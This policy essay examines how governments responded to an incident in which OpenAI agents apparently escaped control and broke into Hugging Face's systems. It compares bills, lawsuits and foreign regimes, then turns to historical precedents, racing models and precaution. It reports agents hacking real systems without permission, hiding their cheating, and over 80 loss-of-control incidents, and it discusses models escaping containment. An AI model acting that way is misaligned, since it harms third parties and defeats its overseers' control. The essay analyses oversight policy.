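Members of Congress were already working on relevant bills before OpenAI's announcement. One from 25 June, almost four weeks earlier, would make frontier developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill with rules on audits and incident reports, followed on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national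 rules for advanced AI* (2026). That was two days after the announcement, so its sponsors must have done most of the drafting before it.

The Senate began to investigate seven weeks after the announcement. On 10 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking stronger action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue, and complained that the company's report left out important details.

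Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the senators that the recent incidents were "our warning shots" and that people might not be so lucky next time. A witness from the industrial security firm Dragos described a near miss in Monterrey, Mexico, where an attacker used AI to try to get into a water utility's control network and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

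President Trump spent much of September 2026 arguing that the danger from AI was exaggerated, and he called the warnings a "hoax" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But on 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies promised internal controls, teams to oversee them, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings.

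*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord set no deadlines at first, but the White House published some in early December. The companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. However, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

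Binding rules made less progress. Eleven AI bills left House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, Republicans blocked two attempts that month to fast-track safety bills. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that three Democrats tried to force a vote on a bill that would set up an AI safety board and make companies share new models with the government before release. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," says one of the three, former technology executive Mark Warner, in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026).

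By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models? | Main power | Republican backing |
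|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | None formally |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before each release | None |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow | One member |

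The SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three bills, would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. None of the three had become law. Senator Bernie Sanders had gone further in September, announcing a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

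### The lawsuits over the break-in

Rather than wait for Congress, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. It wants a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's computer systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI says the suit has no merit but accepts that the breach was serious.

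California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27, about a third, to the public.

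*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. His first point has some force, since Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems, but it is a better argument for suing or regulating more companies than for leaving OpenAI alone.

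The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Each of the two defendants faces a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost them $400,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer it found OpenAI had misled. But Bonta's other demands matter more, because he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

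### Deaths after chatbot use

Governments have made more new law about chatbots and suicide, even though it is much less certain that AI caused those deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother sued that October. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle her case and several others. Because of the settlement, her case will not produce a ruling on whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

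States then sued as well. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and by September was asking a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

California passed new laws before any court had decided what caused any of the deaths. In October 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots, designed to act as friends or partners, to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. From July 2027 operators must also tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That figure would be useful because there is so little information in news reports about how often such conversations happen. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which adds parental controls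 and outside audits of child safety.

Lawmakers seem to need a human victim more than they need proof of cause. The cause of the break-in at Hugging Face was clear, but the victim was a company and the damage was slight. In the chatbot cases the cause was disputed, but each involved a named child who had died and parents who could testify. Companion chatbots were also easier to regulate, because a crisis plan is cheap and few people will argue against protecting children. A limit on frontier models would cost companies far more.

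### The EU, Britain and China

The EU had the broadest law in place when the break-in happened. On 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The timing was a coincidence, since lawmakers had set the date in 2024, but it shows how acting early can spare a government from having to write a law during a crisis. However, the EU also delayed its high-risk rules in the year of the break-in, so passing a law early doesn't guarantee that it will apply on time.

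Britain has relied on expertise more than on law. In 2023 it set up the world's first government institute for testing frontier models, now called the AI Security Institute. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it can publish a worrying result but cannot block a release. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, then repeatedly delayed the bill. Britain may therefore learn of a danger sooner than most countries but have less power to act on it.

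China's leaders have talked about early warning more explicitly than most. On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. Earlier that year China had added AI safety to its national emergency plan.

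Since November 2025, operators of Chinese computer networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour if critical infrastructure is involved. These deadlines are much shorter than any American or European deadline for AI. But the rules cover cybersecurity in general and apply to events that did damage, so they would not cover most near misses with AI. The reports also go to the state, which decides what the public hears. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed requiring a person to take over when a user of a companion chatbot talks explicitly about suicide, which is stricter than California's requirement.

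| | Can the government stop a dangerous general-purpose model? | Who must report AI incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal power | Large developers, under state laws |
| European Union | Yes | Providers of the most powerful models |
| Britain | No specific power | Nobody under a law specific to frontier AI |
| China | Yes, through its control of public services | Network operators, for serious security incidents |

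No country in this comparison requires companies to report near misses in general, as American mines must do for roof falls.

### Why not act sooner?

The most common argument in Washington against restricting AI is competition with China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said at the September hearing. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared her concern. But Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue AI agents operate freely in its economy.

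Gallego's reply is only partly convincing. China's record suggests it would control how people use AI, but it could still train more powerful models as fast as possible. The argument about China also applies much better to a long pause, which could end American companies' lead, than to a duty to report a break-in within 15 days. Reporting takes a few staff a few days, which is too little work to threaten that lead. Ernst herself wanted to strengthen safeguards while development continued.

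Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that people harmed by AI can already sue for negligence, defective products and deceptive practices. California's case shows that states can use such laws too. Some say that existing law is enough, but Ohm still wanted new laws. Criminal law usually depends on what a person intended, so it is hard to apply when nobody intended the attack. He suggested that Congress consider strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof that it was careless, for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure. Lawsuits may deter carelessness, but they come after the harm, and a court may be unable to compensate the victims if the disaster bankrupts the company responsible.

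Some people distrust the companies that are asking for rules. Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy". When Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to slow down, four paying customers of AI services filed a proposed class action, alleging that the leading companies were breaking competition law by coordinating the slowdown. People can reasonably suspect that a large company might welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A company can also make its product sound more powerful by calling it dangerous.

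But the evidence from the break-in mostly suggests that OpenAI was not trying to frighten the public. California says the company kept two-thirds of its alarming incidents to itself, which a company with that aim would be unlikely to do. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight to keep releases on schedule. A company can exaggerate its product's power while playing down specific failures, and outside audits would help with both. As for smaller rivals, the original FRONTIER Act set its requirements by the size of the developer.

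The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has a more practical objection. It opposed two auditing laws that California passed in September because national and international standards were still developing. Companies might have to follow different rules in every state. Congress could solve that problem with a single national law, and OpenAI, which supported the California laws, has asked for one. Until Congress passes one, the alternative to uneven state rules is to have hardly any rules.

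### What changed, and how long it took

By early December 2026 the break-in had changed very little in law, though it had changed a great deal in politics. The two auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, but lawmakers had introduced both in early 2025. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), they create a state register of auditors and a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models. The register is not required until January 2029.

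| Event | Response | Time taken | New binding rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | California's SB 243 | 19 months | Yes |
| Adam Raine's death, April 2025 | Adam's Law | 17 months | Yes |
| Break-in announced, July 2026 | White House monitoring | 2 days | No |
| | Senate inquiry | Under 2 months | No |
| | White House accord | Just over 2 months | No, voluntary |
| | California's lawsuit | Almost 4 months | Not unless a court orders it |
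| | New federal law | None after 4½ months | No |

Four and a half months is a short time for a legislature. The National Institutes of Health took 23 months to turn the scientists' letter on gene splicing into guidelines, and it didn't need a vote in Congress. But researchers had agreed to stop the riskiest gene-splicing experiments in the meantime. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, but no law required it to pause or determines when it may resume.

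If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the Act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If it passed in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, two years after the break-in.

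## Does a disaster lead to good rules?

People who would wait for a disaster before regulating AI usually assume that everyone will understand what went wrong and that governments will then adopt suitable rules. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars commonly say that new regulations follow crises, tragedies or scandals. This doesn't show that most tragedies lead to new regulations, because people easily forget the ones that changed nothing.

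### A short chance to act

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon, who had interviewed people working on American health and transport policy, published a theory of why governments suddenly take up some issues. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the theory, problems, proposals and politics develop mostly separately. Major change becomes possible when a pressing problem, a workable proposal and willing politicians come together in a brief *policy window*. A disaster can be what Kingdon called a *focusing event*, which opens the window by drawing attention to a problem.

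The political opportunity after a disaster usually ends before anyone can write a good law from scratch. Cairney explains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2018) that politicians' attention moves on quickly, while a proposal for major change can take years or decades to develop. In a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon describes specialists who draft proposals, amend them after criticism and put them forward again. When a disaster happens, they present their existing proposals as the answer.

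The winning proposal may therefore fit the disaster badly. Suppose a tenant dies because a bird's nest blocked the flue of her new gas heater. Nobody has drafted a rule on inspecting flues, but a manufacturer has spent years promoting a ban on heaters more than ten years old. The city may pass that ban within weeks, although it would not have saved her.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, tested part of Kingdon's theory in *After Disaster*, which covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He recorded the deaths, the damage and the number of people affected by each event, then measured how much more attention the issue received over about two years. His explanation also included media coverage, attitudes to existing policy and how many groups spoke up, according to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare. His model explained attention to earthquakes better than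 attention to hurricanes, which he attributed to more politics around earthquakes.

Birkland measured attention, not whether new rules followed or worked. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), an unfinished conference paper, he calls his earlier theory "rather mechanistic" and warns that an event may change nothing. An event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but cannot create a policy by itself.

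### The poisonings that brought a drug law

In 1937 American companies could legally sell a new drug without testing its safety. Sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for streptococcal infections, came as a tablet or powder. After a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company reported demand for a liquid version, the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. In September it began shipping 240 gallons around the country.

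On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. The FDA sent out nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists, who recovered more than 234 gallons of the drug. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), the rest, just under six gallons, killed 105 patients, many of them children with sore throats.

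The FDA could seize the drug only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it.

A new law was already close. The Senate had held hearings on a bill in December 1933. At the time, the FDA wanted food standards, factory inspections and a ban on false claims for drugs, among other changes, according to *Part II* of the agency's history of its own powers. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year struggle between interest groups. By 1937, according to Ballentine, the groups had settled most of their arguments, but the bill had stalled in Congress.

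After the deaths, lawmakers added a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938, eight months after the reports from Tulsa. FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) says it is uncertain whether the law could have passed without public support.

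The new section dealt directly with the cause of the poisonings, and the FDA later used it to keep thalidomide off the American market. The thalidomide disaster then helped to pass the 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work, but that law addressed the cause of the harm less directly, because thalidomide was an effective sedative.

Earlier deaths had not changed the law. Dinitrophenol, a slimming drug, had been killing and blinding people for several years by 1937, as the head of the FDA pointed out that autumn. Its victims were scattered across those years, while the elixir killed more than 100 people in about two months, and doctors could trace the deaths to one product. The bill was also much closer to agreement by the time of the elixir deaths. Either difference could explain why Congress acted when it did, and probably both mattered.

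### The shooting that brought no federal law

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. The deaths were sudden, their cause was clear, and the news spread widely within hours. Senators soon proposed extending background checks to sales at gun shows and online. Polls found that more than 80% of Americans supported wider checks.

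The proposal won 54 votes in the Senate on 17 April 2013, six short of the 60 it needed. Congress passed no major gun law until June 2022, after another school shooting, in Uvalde, Texas. But Connecticut and New York tightened their own laws within months of Sandy Hook, so the shooting had some effect where politicians were already willing to act.

| | Dinitrophenol, before 1937 | Elixir, 1937 | Sandy Hook, 2012 |
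|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden harm? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proposal ready? | Still in dispute | Yes | Yes |
| Had the main opponents compromised? | No | Mostly | No |
| New federal law within a year? | No | Yes | No |

Opponents of the Senate proposal argued, correctly, that wider checks would not have stopped the gunman, who used weapons his mother had bought legally, though the checks might have prevented other killings. The more important difference from 1937 was that the two sides still disagreed about whether the government should restrict guns further. The elixir deaths led Congress to pass a bill whose opponents had already won most of the concessions they wanted.

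Three cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest that what people have agreed on before a disaster matters a great deal. Congress already has several AI bills to choose from, but the break-in at Hugging Face did not lead it to pass any of them. A deadlier event might not either if the main objections still stood.

### Would an AI disaster teach the right lesson?

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks an unprepared public would probably misread an AI disaster. She imagines an AI system that runs hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Elmore argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and have some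 idea what to do next.

Her example is plausible because very ill patients often die anyway, so extra deaths would be hard to notice, as they were with Vioxx. But in 1937, no theory of drug safety had prepared the public. A laboratory could still identify the poison, and officials knew which powers they lacked. When a disaster has an obvious cause, it may be enough for investigators and lawmakers to be prepared.

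Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that gave people time to stop it. Any disaster that people survived would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could blame bad users and say that the world urgently needed more powerful AI to defend itself.

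This depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. If systems improve gradually, some may be able to escape control but not to avoid getting caught, and we could learn something about their successors from their failures. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, tried to hide their cheating but got caught. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people get used to such failures, and that each new one is less likely to make the news even if it is slightly worse than the last.

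They also point to Covid-19. Experts had long warned about accidents in virus laboratories, and the pandemic may have started with one, but countries did not agree to ban the riskiest research. The United States did eventually order a new pause, but the response was slow and uncertain for a disaster that killed millions.

A disaster can also provoke strong action against something that did not cause it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, which had not carried them out, partly because some officials already wanted to overthrow its government. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and they accept that politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to impose one. But people who want faster AI development could also use the disaster to advance their own plans.

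Others value accidents mainly for what engineers learn from them. Three astronauts died in January 1967 when fire broke out in the Apollo 1 spacecraft during a rehearsal on the ground. The cabin was full of pure oxygen, and engineers concluded that the fire probably started at a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe. NASA changed the design and later succeeded in six of its seven attempts to land people on the Moon.

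Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI companies could learn as much, because developers train their models without understanding exactly how they work. When a model misbehaves, they can train it until the behaviour becomes rare, but they usually can't find a specific cause like the worn wire. This is a serious limitation, but engineers can sometimes make a system safer without finding the root cause, as Boeing did by putting a steel box around the 787's batteries. A better-isolated test environment could similarly contain a model that nobody fully understands. But unlike a battery, the next model might be able to find a way out, which would make containment less dependable.

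Some campaigners doubt that a disaster is necessary. They argue that politicians could put off action on drug safety because they were seldom in danger themselves, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Once leaders realise this, the campaigners think, they will take AI as seriously as the threat of war. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, but they responded by racing to build them. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said that they wanted nuclear disarmament but failed to agree on how to do it.

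### Why rivals might keep racing

Fear of a catastrophe may not slow a race, even when everyone involved takes the risk seriously. Tan (2026) models this problem mathematically in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first published in December 2025. In the model, two rivals, such as the United States and China, are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual work that people can. Each must decide whether to deploy it first.

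The side that moves first pays the cost of deployment. If its AGI is safe, it wins nearly everything. If not, it suffers a catastrophe. The other side pays nothing and wins almost nothing, but suffers the same catastrophe if the AGI is unsafe. Call the chance that the AGI is safe *q*, the prize *V*, the cost of deployment *I* and each side's loss in a catastrophe *D*. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

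First to deploy: qV − (1 − q)D − I

Second: −(1 − q)D

Moving first is better than coming second when:

qV − (1 − q)D − I > −(1 − q)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same on both sides of the inequality, so it cancels out and leaves qV > I. Each player wants to move first if the expected prize is larger than the cost of deployment, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

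Suppose the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, the prize is 100 and deployment costs 10. The table gives one side's expected payoff before and after a warning shot persuades both sides that a catastrophe would be twice as bad:

| What happens | Catastrophe costs 1,000 | Catastrophe costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| This side deploys first | −460 | −960 |
| The rival deploys first, equally safely | −500 | −1,000 |
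| The rival deploys first, with a 40% chance of safety | −600 | −1,200 |
| The rival deploys later, with a 60% chance of safety | −400 | −800 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

Tan's main result comes from comparing the first two rows. Moving first is better by 40 in both columns, so the warning shot doesn't change the advantage of moving first, even though both sides expect to lose heavily. Tan calls this range of conditions the "suicide region". The problem is worse if each side believes its rival is more careless, as in the third row. The advantage of moving first is then 140, and the warning shot raises it to 240.

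The result holds only if each side expects its rival to deploy anyway, at about the same time and no more safely. The last two rows show what happens when these assumptions change. If the rival would deploy later and use the extra time to make its AGI safer, the costs no longer cancel, so waiting is better, and its advantage is larger after the warning shot. Both sides would also be better off if neither deployed, so each has a reason to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same.

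Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in a 2025 RAND study. In their model, cooperation can last if the harm from unsafe AGI outweighs the advantage of moving first, so a frightening event could help. Tan replies that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, while his describes rivals already racing. That distinction matters less if rivals can still stop and check on each other. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face break-in, though a temporary pause is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the prize.

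Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally. If the two sides agreed in advance to split the prize equally, neither would gain by going first. A government could also require a developer to deposit a large sum, which it would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. Only the side that deployed would pay this penalty, so it would not cancel out as the shared harm from a catastrophe does. To match the total harm to both sides, the penalty in Tan's model would have to be 2D, or twice the harm to each side. Nobody could pay that if the catastrophe were human extinction, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some reckless deployments. Tan therefore accepts that a warning shot could slow the race if it led governments to adopt measures like these.

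## When is it better to wait for evidence, and when to act?

Both missed warnings and excessive precautions have killed people, so neither "better safe than sorry" nor "wait for proof" is always right. The better choice depends on a few quantities, such as the chance of a disaster and the chance of a warning, which a short calculation can combine.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is deciding whether to restrict a new technology. All the figures here are imaginary and in billions of dollars. The restriction costs 10, and a disaster costs 1,000. The restriction would cut the loss from a disaster by 80%, to 200. There is a 5% chance that a disaster is coming.

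If the government acts now, it pays 10 for certain and has a 5% chance of losing 200, so the average cost is:

10 + 0.05 × 200 = 20

If it never acts, the average cost is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. But waiting differs from never acting, because a warning may come in time. Call the chance of a usable warning *s*, if a disaster is on its way. With a warning, the government pays 10 for the restriction and still loses 200, a total of 210. Without one, it loses 1,000. The average cost of waiting is:

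0.05 × [210s + 1,000(1 − s)] = 50 − 39.5s

Waiting is cheaper than acting now when:

50 − 39.5s < 20

s > 30 / 39.5 ≈ 0.76

The government should therefore wait only if it has a better than 76% chance of a usable warning.

If the chance of disaster is only 1%, acting now costs 10 + 0.01 × 200 = 12. Waiting costs 10 − 7.9s, which is at most 10, so waiting is better even if no warning could come. If there can be no warning, the government should start to act when the chance of disaster passes 1.25%, because the restriction then prevents an average loss of 0.0125 × 800 = 10, which equals the cost of the restriction.

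A 76% chance of a usable warning is hard to reach, because evidence has to appear, somebody has to recognise it, and the government has to respond before the disaster. Even if each step succeeds nine times in ten, *s* is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The slow response to the Hugging Face break-in suggests that the last step may be the weakest for AI.

The example assumes that a government that waits never responds to a false alarm. If there is instead a 10% chance that it does when no disaster is coming, the cost of waiting rises by 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95, and the required chance of a usable warning rises from 76% to 78%. False alarms make little difference here because acting at once would also have cost 10.

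### Cheap measures and late remedies

The cost of acting makes a much larger difference. This table gives the chance of a usable warning above which waiting is the better choice:

| Cost of acting | 1% chance of disaster | 5% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 5 | 38% | 88% | 94% |
| 10 | Always wait | 76% | 89% |
| 20 | Always wait | 51% | 77% |
| 30 | Always wait | 26% | 65% |

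Two people can therefore agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to wait, because one is considering a much less burdensome measure than the other. A duty to report incidents might belong in the top row, while a halt to all frontier training might belong well below the bottom one.

Cheap measures usually prevent less of the loss. Suppose one costs 1 and prevents only 10% of it. If the chance of disaster is 5%, the government should still take the measure at once unless the chance of a usable warning is above 81%.

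The figures in the table also depend on a late restriction working as well as an early one. If a late restriction prevented only 40% of the loss, perhaps because copies of a dangerous AI model had already spread, the total loss from a disaster would be 610 even with a warning. The average loss from waiting would then be 50 − 19.5s. Even if a warning were certain (s = 1), that would be 30.5, which is still more than the 20 lost by acting now. People who fear lock-in can therefore oppose waiting even if they think warnings are likely.

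### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting can be worth some sacrifice if it gives people time to learn. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) worked out what this means for irreversible decisions, and the economist Claude Henry reached the same result that year. The gain from delaying such a decision to learn more is called *quasi-option value*, or often just option value.

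OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farmland. Suppose the crops would be worth 80 in the first period and 120 in the second. The forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second it is worth 300 if scientists find something valuable in it, such as a useful plant, and 40 if they don't, and the two are equally likely. The choices compare like this:

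Clear now: 80 + 120 = 200

Keep forever: 20 + 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 40 = 190

Wait, then decide: 20 + 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 120 = 230

A government that had to decide today would clear the forest. It does better by waiting, because it can then keep the forest if the scientists find something and clear it if they don't. The option value is 30, the difference between the value of waiting and that of the best immediate choice.

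That gain depends on learning. If nobody studied the forest, the government would still be guessing in the second period, and waiting would be worth only 190. The OECD concludes that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce ignorance. Waiting would likewise gain nothing if an AI danger showed no signs before the disaster.

The forest example favours delaying the step that nobody can undo, clearing the trees. People can use the same argument to oppose either AI regulation or the release of a powerful AI model, depending on which they consider irreversible, and both sides can be partly right. The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, but neither can the chance to prevent warming that has already happened.

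A legislature can repeal a rule, so a rule is usually easier to reverse than the release of an AI model that anyone can copy. But repeal can take years, and it does not bring back a company that closed or a patient who died waiting for a drug. Suppose that, in the worked example, the government would notice halfway through if no disaster was coming and repeal the restriction, saving half its cost. Acting now would then cost 15.25 on average instead of 20, and waiting would be better only if the chance of a usable warning were at least 88%. If instead the restriction became entrenched and its cost rose to 30, a 26% chance would be enough. Expiry dates and regular reviews, which the first gene-splicing guidelines lacked, therefore strengthen the case for acting early.

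Option value has limits as a guide to policy. The original result concerned all-or-nothing choices, but a government can usually choose how strict to be, and some economists have argued that the result often fails for choices of degree. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that it holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Fisher is not neutral, since he helped discover the result, but others can check the mathematics behind the reply.

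Option value may also be small. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than correctly valuing the forests' ordinary benefits. For AI, too, the size and likelihood of the harm may matter more than the value of waiting to learn.

### The precautionary principle

People use the name "precautionary principle" for very different rules. Under the weak form, a lack of certainty is not a sufficient reason to delay protection. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, limits this rule to threats of serious or irreversible damage and to "cost-effective measures".

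The strong form of the precautionary principle rules out an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982), an activity should not go ahead until people fully understand the harm it might do. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

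The law professor Richard Stewart divides the principle into four versions, which would have very different consequences for AI:

| Version | Rule | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | Governments may set rules before anyone proves a danger |
| Margin of safety | Stay below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Developers stop well short of a dangerous ability |
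| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards unless the risk is negligible | Every frontier developer must match the most secure one |
| Prohibition | Ban the activity unless the risk is negligible | No release until the developer proves safety |

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) does not object to the weak form of the principle. He calls it a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem.

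Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. Suppose an AI model might help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The strong form requires the government to block it. But the same model might help scientists develop a vaccine, so blocking it also creates a health risk, and the strong form forbids that too. Sunstein concludes that the principle "leads in no direction at all".

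Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Losses bother them more than missed gains of the same size, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. After Fukushima, for example, a reactor accident was much easier to picture than deaths from coal smoke. Applied to the worked example, his objection is that supporters of precaution set the cost of acting too low because they leave out the harm a restriction can cause.

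Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong form of the principle mainly assigns the burden of proof. Under it, companies must study a product's risks before it harms anyone, but they don't have to remove every risk, and regulators can still weigh trade-offs. This is a good answer to the charge that the principle causes paralysis, because American drug companies have had to show since 1938 that new drugs are safe, and the FDA still approves drugs.

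Requiring proof from the company is a weaker answer to Sunstein's concern about the hidden harms of caution. It avoids the deadlock by treating the risk of going without the product as less urgent, yet some patients have died waiting for a drug. How much this matters depends on what the company must prove. Requiring developers to test for specific dangers and publish the results is quite practical, but requiring them to prove a general-purpose AI model safe in every use would amount to a ban, because nobody knows how to do that.

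The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, writing about climate change, defends precaution differently. He would apply it only to realistic possibilities, and only where comparing costs and benefits does not give an answer. The first condition rules out far-fetched fears, which would otherwise justify banning almost anything. But if the dangers of an AI model and of blocking it are both realistic, Sunstein's problem remains, and somebody has to judge which is worse.

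Sunstein suggests that a more practical way to apply the weak form is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. This fits the worked example well, since research and disclosure cost much less than controls.

### Should AI policy wait for evidence?

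Many people who want to delay strict AI rules ask for "evidence-based" policy. The phrase is hard to oppose, but it can mean either that a government waits for others to produce the evidence or that it makes rules that produce it.

In July 2025 Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and 19 colleagues argued for the second. They wanted governments to encourage testing of AI systems before release, monitor harm after release, and make large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to get around an AI model's safeguards to study them and can lose their accounts or face legal action for doing so.

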